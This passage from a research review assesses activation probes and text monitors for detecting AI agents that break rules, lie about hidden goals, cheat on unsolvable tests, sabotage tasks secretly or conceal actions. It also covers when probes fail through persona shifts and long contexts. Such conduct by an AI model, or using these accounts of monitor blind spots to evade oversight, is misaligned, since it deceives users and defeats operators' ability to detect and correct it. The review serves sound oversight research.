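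The results of the two tests are also hard to reconcile. If a run has twelve steps before its decisive step, removing the last seven leaves its first five. Yet windows cut this way gave an AUROC of about 90%, while a fixed number of opening steps gave 80% at best on average. Some of the cut windows may be longer than ten steps, which would help. But their length also varies with the length of the run, so the detector may pick up signs of how long the agent kept going, the same problem that inflated Ozmen and Majumdar's score.

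Li and colleagues report no text-only baseline. The number of steps and the kind of task alone might predict much of the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting a false report requires activations.

When the detector was used in a later experiment to select runs for correction, it flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive test runs and 48 of the 250 honest ones, which works out to a miss rate of 14% and a false positive rate of 19%. These rates might be tolerable when half of all runs are deceptive, as they were by design in this experiment. If one run in a hundred were deceptive, only about one alarm in 23 would be correct. Even that may be optimistic, because every test run involved an obstacle, and the study doesn't show how often the detector would flag an agent whose tools all worked.

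### A look-ahead test without negative cases

In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict harmful commands one step ahead. They gave 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks to agents that run shell commands, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They applied a linear probe to one layer at the last token before the agent began its next output. Even what they call current-step detection is a forecast, because the agent hasn't yet written the command. Accuracy averaged 97.32% across the three models on tasks not used to train the probe.

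Part of this accuracy could come from recognising malicious tasks. The test included every step of the harmless tasks but only the harmful steps and refusals from the malicious ones. A probe that detected only whether a task was malicious would therefore misclassify only the refusals. Llama's test runs contained 16 clear refusals in a set of 469 steps, so such a probe would score roughly 97%, compared with the actual probe's 99.15%. Gemma's results are more convincing because its test runs contained 27 clear refusals in a set of only 86 steps. A probe that detected only malicious tasks would score about 69% on that set, and calling every step harmless would score 84%. The actual probe scored 95.35%, which suggests that it does distinguish an agent about to comply from one about to refuse.

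The probe also did better than the text monitors, although they could read the finished command. The best monitor trailed the probe by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. But as in the SafeDream comparison, none of the monitors had been trained on the benchmark's labels, so the probe's lead may not come from its access to activations.

For the look-ahead test, Luo and colleagues checked whether the same probe raised an alarm at the step just before each harmful one. They report an accuracy of 92.31% for Llama (12 of 13 steps) and 96.77% for Qwen (30 of 31). All 44 steps came before a harmful command, so the figures measure only the share of breaches caught. A monitor that raised an alarm at every step would score 100%. Gemma had no usable cases because it tended to attempt the whole attack in its first command. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds,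 Qwen's average accuracy fell to 89.68%.

The look-ahead result may even count against the probe. The training set contained no preparatory steps from malicious tasks, so the probe never learned to treat them as harmless, and it flagged nearly all of them in the look-ahead test. We would expect this from a probe that responds to the malicious request, which is in the context from the start. Such a probe would also flag preparatory steps that led to no harmful action, so the test would need to include such steps as negative cases to show early warning.

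Similarly, the probe did not reliably detect the danger when the user's request was harmless and the malicious instruction arrived in a tool's output. This case is closer to what a turn-by-turn monitor has to handle, because an agent whose commitment erodes over a long task also starts from a harmless request. Luo and colleagues rightly call their look-ahead results preliminary.

### Decisions that precede the written reasoning

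Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a text monitor may be able to intervene before the action. A probe gives additional warning if it can detect the coming action from the activations before the written reasoning reveals it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes can predict, before a model starts reasoning, whether it will call a tool. The study tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on examples that each contained a user's request and a list of available tools, which was sometimes empty. The researchers recorded activations just before the first reasoning token and at intervals through the reasoning, and trained a separate probe for each position. Before any reasoning, the best layer's AUROC was above 90% for both models on both benchmarks, and above 95% in three of the four cases.

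The probes' performance dipped around 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 100% by the end. Each position had its own probe, so the dip can't come from using a probe at a position it wasn't trained for. Builders who want an early reading would therefore do better to take it before the reasoning starts than a few sentences in. That early reading matched the one at the end of the reasoning in somewhat more than 80% of cases, so the model may sometimes change course while it reasons.

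The prompt often makes it clear whether the model will call a tool, so predicting that decision before the reasoning begins doesn't by itself show that the model has made up its mind and that the reasoning is for show. If someone asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a reader can guess that the model won't call it. If the list of tools is empty, the model can't call one. A text classifier could use the same clues, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one as a baseline. Mendi and Bent did, for the decision to speak or stay silent, and their probe had at most a modest lead over it before the reasoning began.

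Adding or subtracting the direction changed some of the decisions, which is some evidence that it does more than reflect the prompt. For a monitor, the finding mainly supports reading activations at the end of the context, before each action. It doesn't show that a decision to break a rule is present several steps earlier, because each example was a single request, with no long task in which a commitment could erode.

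### A direction that rises under pressure

A monitor could also track the conditions that lead to a breach instead of the decision itself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes signals that might work for this. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model to find a direction in its activations for each emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

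In one example, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The reading on the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. An early warning needs this kind of rise before the model cheats. But the transcript recorded each failed attempt, and a count of failed tests would have risen too. We also can't tell from one example how often the reading rises when the model goes on to work honestly.

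The direction could still be useful if the text gave no sign of trouble. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model cheated more often, sometimes while its reasoning read as calm and methodical. A text monitor looking for agitation would have missed those cases. However, the researchers had altered the activations in these runs, so the results show that desperation can be present in the activations without appearing in the text, but not how often this happens in normal use.

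Anthropic suggests using these directions as an early warning, but they are mostly local, meaning that they follow whichever emotion matters for what the model is writing or about to write. In a test where the model handled a company's email, the "desperate" direction rose when the model read a desperate message from someone else. It also rose during a coding session when the model detected that it was using up its token budget. A monitor would need to ignore both increases. Because the directions don't hold a lasting state, a cumulative sum would mostly count difficult situations, as it would on the Assistant Axis.

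### Why one emotion can't cover every breach

Anthropic applied the same method to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published the results in the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing). Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out an apparent tension between two analyses in the card. In one, desperation rose before the model cheated on tasks it couldn't solve. In the other, positive emotions were associated with more destructive actions and negative emotions with more stopping to think.

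An alarm for desperation would therefore catch an agent that is stuck but might miss one that confidently deletes the wrong files. The timing of the signal can also mislead. In a case that Peiris takes from the system card, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Desperation rose during its honest attempts and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. It rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, and then the directions for hope and satisfaction became dominant as the model presented a false proof. A monitor would have needed a record of the earlier steps to catch this, because the final step showed nothing alarming.

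Peiris offers an explanation that covers both analyses. The model may represent the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or a clear path ahead, and the emotion directions may pick up only the part of this that people usually describe in emotional language. That would explain why the desperation reading drops as soon as the model finds a way forward, honest or not. The explanation is plausible but very flexible, because one can describe a fitting situation for almost any pattern after seeing it. The two analyses also don't strictly contradict each other, since different kinds of misbehaviour can have different precursors.

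Peiris proposes a test that could separate the two views. The system card describes episodes in which the model concealed its actions. It reports sparse autoencoder features for these episodes, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but no emotion readings. If the emotion directions stayed flat while those features were active, an emotion monitor would miss concealment, which is perhaps the behaviour an operator would most want to catch.

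### Sabotage probes against text monitors

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. Probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its reply would be safe, and at spotting deliberately dishonest answers to dangerous requests. But internal methods gave no advantage to an agent that audits other models, and one study found probes ineffective at detecting lies about a hidden goal.

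Their own comparison is much larger. They trained probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. Then they tested the probes on agents carrying out sabotage, without training on any of the test environments. In half the runs on the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the system prompt gave the agent a hidden side task. For example, a user asked the agent to pay friends back for a trip, and the agent also scheduled a payment to another account and labelled it "resort fees".

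The researchers adapted a lie detector to detect sabotage by adding a question after every tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", recorded the probe's score, and did the same with "Yes". They used the difference between the two scores as the reading. If the agent has just made the secret payment, "No" is a lie and should score higher than "Yes".

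The next table gives results on BashArena, a second benchmark, where agents do system administration. The text monitor is Claude Haiku 5.5, which was given the agent's messages, actions and tool results but not its reasoning or system prompt. The probe combines activations from several layers, using both their average and how they vary together across tokens. "Sabotage caught" is the share of positive steps flagged at a 1% false positive rate.

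| Agent | Sabotage caught, text monitor | Sabotage caught, probe | AUROC, text monitor | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 73% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | 66% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 92% | 96.7% | 99.1% |

The AUROCs are nearly equal, but on Qwen the probe caught twice as much sabotage. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would give an operator too many false alarms, so detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the thresholds people would use.

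Other models were sometimes stronger text monitors than Haiku. Kimi K3 caught 76% of the sabotage in its own BashArena runs when it read them as text. In its SHADE-Arena runs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1%, counting a blocked request as an alarm, while the best probe caught 64.5%. The best kind of probe also varied. A simple linear probe did best on Nemotron's SHADE-Arena runs, where it caught 45.6%, but it caught only 16.4% on Kimi K3's.

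The comparison is fairer than most because the probes had to work in unfamiliar environments, but it still favours them in one respect. The agent's system prompt contained the side task, and the text monitors could not see that prompt. The agent's activations could reflect it through attention, assuming the prompt was still in the context when the researchers recorded the activations. Detecting the prompt can't explain the whole result, though, because steps before the sabotage began counted as negative cases, and a probe that detected only the prompt would flag those too. On Qwen's SHADE-Arena runs, such a probe could reach an AUROC of at most about 83%, well below the 98.7% that Hollinsworth and colleagues report for their strongest probe.

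The same labelling means the study doesn't test early warning. A probe that flagged each of the three steps before the secret payment would have made three errors. Every step after the start of the sabotage counted as positive, even a harmless one, so a probe could also succeed by recognising sabotage already in the transcript. Relabelling the early steps wouldn't make this a test of erosion, because these agents had their hidden instructions from the start and so had no commitment that could erode.

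The false alarm rate also applies to single steps. Qwen's honest BashArena runs averaged 78 steps, so at 1% per step about 54% of them would raise at least one alarm if the errors were independent. An operator would need a stricter threshold or an easy way to check alarms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no text monitor could detect. They used versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions can deny the same goal in the same words, but the denial is a lie only for the version that has that goal. In one such pair, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. Because the wording didn't distinguish them, the probe had to rely on information from the model itself.

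Across eight versions with hidden goals, the results ranged from 63% to 99.7%. In a simpler method, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. An operator who could read the model's output probabilities would have caught these lies about as well without a probe.

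## When the meaning of a probe changes during a conversation

Every rule for comparing readings across turns, from a simple drop to a cumulative sum, assumes that the probe measures the same thing at turn 50 as at turn 1. If the meaning of the probe's direction changes, the reading can stay steady even though the model's commitment has completely reversed. This section covers changes in meaning caused by the conversation itself, and the next describes how long inputs and new subject areas can also make a probe's readings unreliable.

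### Fitting a factuality direction

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote sets of yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation. For a conversation about the model's consciousness, they included "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

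The researchers put each question to the model twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This shows how the model represents a right and a wrong answer, whichever it would have chosen itself. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate right answers from wrong ones, which gave them a "factuality" direction. To follow a set of questions through a conversation, they computed a margin:

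$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the regression's score before it is converted to a probability, $a_i^+$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. A positive margin means right answers score higher overall. If the margin turns negative, the direction has inverted for those questions.

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the direction on questions with no earlier conversation, and it inverted very easily. After three short turns in which a user announced that it was opposite day and the model gave two reversed answers, the margin on held-out science questions became negative, as did the margin for an "ethics" direction. The regression had perhaps found the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. For the main experiments, they therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions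 to the training data, still labelled by what is true. They also chose the layer where the direction worked best on held-out generic questions in every context, including the conversations they wanted to study.

### What changed and what didn't

The researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had written the assistant's replies. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In the other, written by a language model, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for generic questions, but in both conversations it turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic, despite the opposite-day training. This happened at essentially every layer where the researchers could read factuality reliably.

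Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the share it got right, in percent.

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

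Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 0% means that the model consistently took the opposite position. Its answers on general facts hardly changed, so checking the probe during use with general facts alone would have missed the change. The identity questions fell in between, perhaps because an assistant that calls itself a god is also making a claim about what it is.

The representations changed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying someone else's words, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could. Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, presented as Gemma's own writing, barely moved the margin, and a story about a language model gaining consciousness moved it only somewhat more. The 12B version of Gemma showed weaker inversions than the 27B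 version, and the 4B version showed little change, though this may be because small models make less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B inverted on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the main test could not be run on it.

The researchers chose a handful of conversations for their strange content, so the results show that a direction can invert but not how often this happens in ordinary use. They studied truth and, briefly, ethics, so a direction for whether an action is authorised might behave differently. The same worry still applies, because after many turns of working in a certain way, an agent might represent an action as permitted because it fits what the agent has been doing.

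### How a monitor can miss a reversal

A monitor normally scores only the answer the model gives, not both possible answers. The invented scores below show why this matters. The correct answer to both questions is "No", and any score above zero counts as factual.

| Question | Turn | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Margin | Model's answer | Monitor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can chakras mend a broken bone? | 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 | No | 3.0 |
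| Can chakras mend a broken bone? | 10 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −4.0 | Yes | 2.5 |
| Can sound cross a vacuum? | 0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | 8.0 | No | 4.0 |
| Can sound cross a vacuum? | 10 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 7.0 | No | 3.5 |

On the chakra question, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one, but the monitor's reading only falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and stays on the factual side. The reversal appears only in the margin, which requires also scoring the answer the model did not give. Adding the margins for all the questions together can still hide the reversal, because the total falls from 13 to 3 but stays positive. Topic questions therefore need a separate margin.

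Something similar can happen in an ordinary conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then froze it and had the user ask again. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80 questions wrong both times, and the probe's reading rose on 79 of them. A probe that tracked correctness should not rise when the model repeats a mistake. Tran suggests that the probe follows the answer the model sticks to. The pattern also appeared on questions that the probe had not seen in training, and results from Llama-3-8B gave it some support, but it did not hold up on four other models.

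### A changed belief or a role

The inversion has two possible explanations. The model may have come to represent false claims about chakras as true. Or it may be playing a role that the conversation suggests, in which case the direction separates claims that fit the role from claims that don't.

If the model's belief has changed, the probe still works in the sense that it reads what the model now treats as true. The model's false claim is then not a lie, so a lie detector should not flag it, and the operator can find the error only by comparing the claim with outside facts. If the model is playing a role, a positive reading means only that a statement is in character. A better probe might still find the truth elsewhere in the activations. But the role can change at any turn, so checking the probe once, early in the conversation, gives little assurance about later turns. Under either explanation,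 an operator can't treat a positive reading as evidence that a claim is true.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is playing a role rather than changing its belief. When they replayed a script in which two language models argued over whether they were conscious, Gemma's representations switched back and forth with the side it was playing. In another test, they added one user turn to the chakra conversation, announcing an evaluation and asking the model to review its replies. After the model criticised its replies, the margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers, though it did not become positive. A settled belief should be harder to reverse. But this argument is weaker for a language model than for a person, because only the context changes during a conversation, and anything we might call the model's belief about chakras could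 be as short-lived as a role.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used a truth probe to score false claims that those people would have believed. A persona prompt got the model to adopt the identity in every check but barely changed the probe's scores. Training on harmful examples that make a model broadly misaligned moved the scores of false claims about historical atrocities 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, while training on a historical persona moved them 0.05 of the way. When challenged, the misaligned model also defended 56% of its false claims, compared with 14% for the persona-trained models.

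These results fit the idea that a model can play a role without changing what it represents as true, but they make the inversion in Gemma harder to explain. If playing Darwin doesn't change the truth direction, a conversation about chakras shouldn't either. The difference may be that a persona prompt makes the pretence explicit, as the science-fiction stories did, whereas the assistant in the chakra conversation seems to have made the claims as its own. But the opposite-day prompt was also explicit, and it inverted the simpler probe. The two studies also used different models and trained their probes on different data, so they don't establish why their results differ.

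### Directions that depend on the persona

Changes of persona can affect directions for character traits as well as truth. Researchers usually extract a trait's direction while the model acts as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracted these directions under prompted personas and found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour.

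This suggests that a probe may become less accurate as the model leaves its default persona, which is when an operator most needs it. Lu and colleagues tracked models along the Assistant Axis and found that they moved away from that persona within 15 turns of therapy-like conversation. But the ICML experiment set the persona with a prompt, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a probe would lose if the persona changed gradually.

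A probe's reading can also reverse instead of fading. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which tasks each model would choose. On Gemma, the probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations. When a prompt told Gemma it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher, by 1.84 standard deviations. A classifier that read only the text also reversed under a prompt to lie, so the persona prompt alone may explain this result.

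Harmful requests give better evidence that something inside the model changed. Gilg and colleagues filled in replies that carried out harmful tasks and matching harmless ones. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under a prompted evil persona. The text classifier scored the harmful versions lower under both. A monitor that treated a low probe score as a sign of harm would therefore have worked for the assistant but failed for the evil persona. The clear reversal occurred only in Gemma, while in Qwen the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

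### Steering can reverse its effect

If a direction's meaning changes, pushing the activations along it may no longer do what the operator intends. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with another direction, which predicts whether the right answer is "Yes" and was fitted at the token just before the model answers. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer yes, as expected. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to answer no. On the consciousness questions, the effect did not reverse, even after the full conversation.

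A correction that works on short prompts could therefore make things worse at turn 40, and success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself controls the model's answers, because the researchers fitted the two directions at different tokens.

The effect of steering can also depend on the model's persona. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along their preference direction while it answered open-ended questions, and a judge rated how evil the replies were. Steering raised the average rating from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona, but the rating stayed near the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, under the default assistant. Steering seems to have strengthened whichever character the model was playing.

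### Fitting a probe on more varied contexts

The obvious remedy is to fit the probe on examples from many contexts, and researchers have tested parts of this approach. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that shows why it can help. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the expected answer, because the two always match. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank every case the wrong way round.

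In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable despite the first probe's near-zero score. However, the second probe had twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. Fitting the second probe also required labelled examples of the model lying, which an operator may not have.

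Opposite-day training also fits the probe on mixed contexts, yet the chakra questions still inverted. Mixed contexts rule out an alternative meaning only if they separate it from the intended one. Opposite day separates the truth from the answer that an instruction calls for, but not from a position that the assistant has gradually adopted. For that, the builder would need training conversations in which the model has gradually adopted a false position, labelled by what is true. None of these studies tried this.

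Direct evidence shows that training a probe on several personas helps it work on new ones. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on a fixed total of 2,000 tasks, drawn from either one persona or four. The average correlation between a probe's predictions and the preferences of a persona left out of training was 0.49 with one training persona and 0.71 with four. All of these personas came from prompts. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the predictions of a probe trained on the default assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. Training on several prompted personas may therefore give little protection when a model's weights have changed.

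In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instead collected activations from a model playing honest and deceptive characters, found the three main directions along which the characters differed, and trained probes only on projections onto those directions. These probes usually transferred better to unfamiliar datasets than probes trained on whole activations, but some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Adding characters did not steadily improve the results. The researchers tested only Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and neither this study nor Gilg's followed a probe through a long conversation.

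The wording of the training prompts also needs to vary. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions for whether a model represents itself as being under evaluation. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings and identical tasks averaged 0.37. A thousand examples with a single wording would give a precise estimate of a direction that is largely specific to that wording. A builder with limited time should write more versions of the prompt before collecting more tasks.

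Fitting a new probe for late turns can create the problem it is meant to solve. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 prompts about deceiving rivals and fitted a new probe for each prompt on conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, the new probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the true bit, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the new one scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, so accuracy on examples where the model behaves well can't show which probe to trust. Frozen probes aren't always safer, though. In a harder game, where the model had to infer the bit, one frozen probe fell to 0.282, while new probes fitted on both allies and rivals reached 1.000.

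### Asking test questions in a copy of the conversation

A monitor can also check for a reversal during the conversation. At each turn, software adds a fixed question to a copy of the conversation, records the answer and discards the copy, so the question never enters the real conversation. The model can reuse its stored keys and values, so it has to process only the new tokens.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used this method to train a model to persuade. Another model plays the person to be persuaded, and after each of its replies the software asks it three yes/no questions in a copy, such as whether it has become more open to the proposal. With $p_t$ for the model's output probabilities at turn $t$, the score for a question and its change since the start are

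$$s_t=p_t(\text{yes})-p_t(\text{no}),\qquad \Delta_t=s_t-s_0.$$

The persuader earned a reward whenever the average score rose from one turn to the next. With this reward, it gained full acceptance in 52.5% of the test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version without it. The answers therefore seem to carry useful information about where a conversation is heading. *BayesBench* (2026) uses a similar method to track a model's opinion of who was wrong in a social dispute as new facts arrive. Both methods use the model's output probabilities instead of a probe, and neither study tests whether the answers give early warning of a broken commitment.

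A builder with a probe could fill in both answers in the copy and compute the margin. If the margin on a topic question changes sign, the direction no longer means what it did at the start, and the operator should stop relying on it for that topic. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar in a test on sabotage, where they compared a lie detector's scores for "No" and "Yes" after each tool call, but they did not compare the scores with a starting value. Using the margin to detect erosion, or to check a probe at every turn, remains untested.

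The starting value matters because models get some questions wrong from the outset. Gemma answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation began, so a monitor that flagged any score below 100% would raise an alarm at turn 0. A change from the starting value isn't always erosion, because in a dispute like those in *BayesBench*, a model should change its opinion when it receives relevant new information.

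The questions have to be about the commitment itself, since a model's general knowledge can stay intact when it reverses its position on the topic at hand. Asking the model to state its rule isn't enough, because models in Zhu and Yuan's study could usually restate a rule they had just broken. Asking about the next action, such as whether the agent would email a particular ineligible client, seems more promising.

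Asking a test question can also change the answer, since, as Lampinen and colleagues note, the question itself might shift the role the model is playing. Asking it in a copy keeps the real conversation unaffected, but the answer can still be distorted. In the chakra conversation, announcing an evaluation and asking for a review partly undid the inversion. A test question that sounds like an evaluation could therefore get a reassuring answer from a model that would otherwise have carried on as before, so it is safer to phrase it as something the user might ask next.

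## Long inputs, unfamiliar traffic and updated models

A probe can also fail because the conversations it monitors differ from its training data (distribution shift) or because the operator has changed the model. For example, TACIT's lead over the best guard model fell from 24 points to less than 5 on benchmarks left out of its training. Long inputs, new topics and model updates each need a different remedy, so a builder has to find out which is causing the errors.

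### Inputs much longer than the training data

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training inputs were short, with single-message attacks under 10,000 tokens. To make long test inputs, they padded other requests with code from GitHub repositories until the prompt was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

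The table gives error rates in percent. Its last two columns cover conversations of several turns.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
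| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| MultiMax probe, 20 vectors | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

On short attacks, the mean linear probe missed only 13.69% and the attention probe 9.98%, so testing only short inputs would not have revealed a problem. In long inputs, averaging diluted the harmful request in both probes, while the MultiMax probe picked up stray high scores in harmless text. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe for further tests that averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average, which largely avoids both problems.

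Adding long inputs to the training data also worked, cutting the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the probe's design was not causing the misses. But it made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The overall weighted error was 2.38%, only slightly better than the selected probe's 2.64%, and many of the study's results have wide error bars. Windowed pooling with short training data is therefore the better place to start.

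Training probes on a wider range of moderate lengths may also help. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) compared probes that estimate the spread of a model's numerical predictions. A probe trained on sequences of 10 to 20 numbers was slightly less well calibrated outside that range than one trained on sequences of 3 to 40.

A turn-by-turn monitor is less affected by dilution because it pools the tokens of one turn rather than the whole conversation. But its readings can still depend on the conversation's length. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that the norm (magnitude) of activations grows with the context, which can make probes generalise poorly. Suppose a probe for commitment reads 5 at the start of a conversation, and activation norms are 20% larger near the end. Ignoring the probe's offset, a fall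 to 4.2 would read as 5.04, and the monitor would miss it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, dealt with this by splitting text into overlapping 128-token sections, which a separate model read one at a time. This doesn't work for detecting erosion, because the activations then contain no information about the earlier conversation. A builder could instead scale every activation vector to the same magnitude before applying the probe, though that would discard any information the magnitude carried. Testing the probe on long harmless conversations would show whether the scaling had removed the trend.

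### Conversations that escalate gradually

In Kramár and colleagues' study, the multi-turn conversations most closely resemble slow erosion. The attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become openly malicious over several turns. The harmless conversations follow a similar path but never become malicious, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting talk about hacking.

The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, compared with 8.58% of short ones, even though the training data included synthetic multi-turn conversations. Its input covered the whole conversation, including the openly malicious request, so a miss means the probe never flagged the attack, even at the end.

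The linear probe with a moving average missed 5.41% of attacks but flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations. If one security conversation in a hundred were an attack, about one in 16 of the selected probe's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 80 for the moving average. Neither rate would justify blocking users automatically. The selected probe could still help decide which conversations to check more carefully, but the moving average would flag most of them.

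Part of the difference comes from the alarm thresholds, which the researchers chose on short prompts, using no multi-turn conversations and no difficult harmless ones. Raising the moving-average probe's threshold would have reduced its false alarms and increased its misses, so these figures don't show which probe would do better at the same false positive rate. A builder should choose the threshold using data that includes gradual escalation and harmless conversations that resemble it.

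The test was also small. Every false positive rate in the last column is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test used 61 harmless conversations. If so, the selected probe would have flagged 7 of them, and its underlying false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The moving average would have flagged 46, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which reduced the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. But another of the 100 versions often had a much lower test error than the one they kept. They suspect that a more suitable mix of validation data would have narrowed this gap.

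These probes read only the user's side and detect malicious intent, and the researchers didn't test whether a probe could flag an attack partway through. An eroding commitment may be harder to detect because the attacks end with an explicit request, while an agent can drift away from a rule without anyone asking it to.

### New styles and subjects

A probe may fail even on short inputs if their style is unfamiliar. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data, the probes separated deceptive from honest text with an AUROC of at least 0.998, but performance collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. Narrow training data probably explains why the original probes seemed to get worse as models grew, since training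 on varied styles restored performance in both the 4B and 27B models.

The study also tested whether the probes detected only the model's uncertainty about the next token. AUROC changed by at most 0.004 when the researchers removed the part of the signal that uncertainty could explain, so the probes were detecting more than uncertainty. A single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered the signal. If a linear probe fails on new data, it may need more dimensions as well as more examples.

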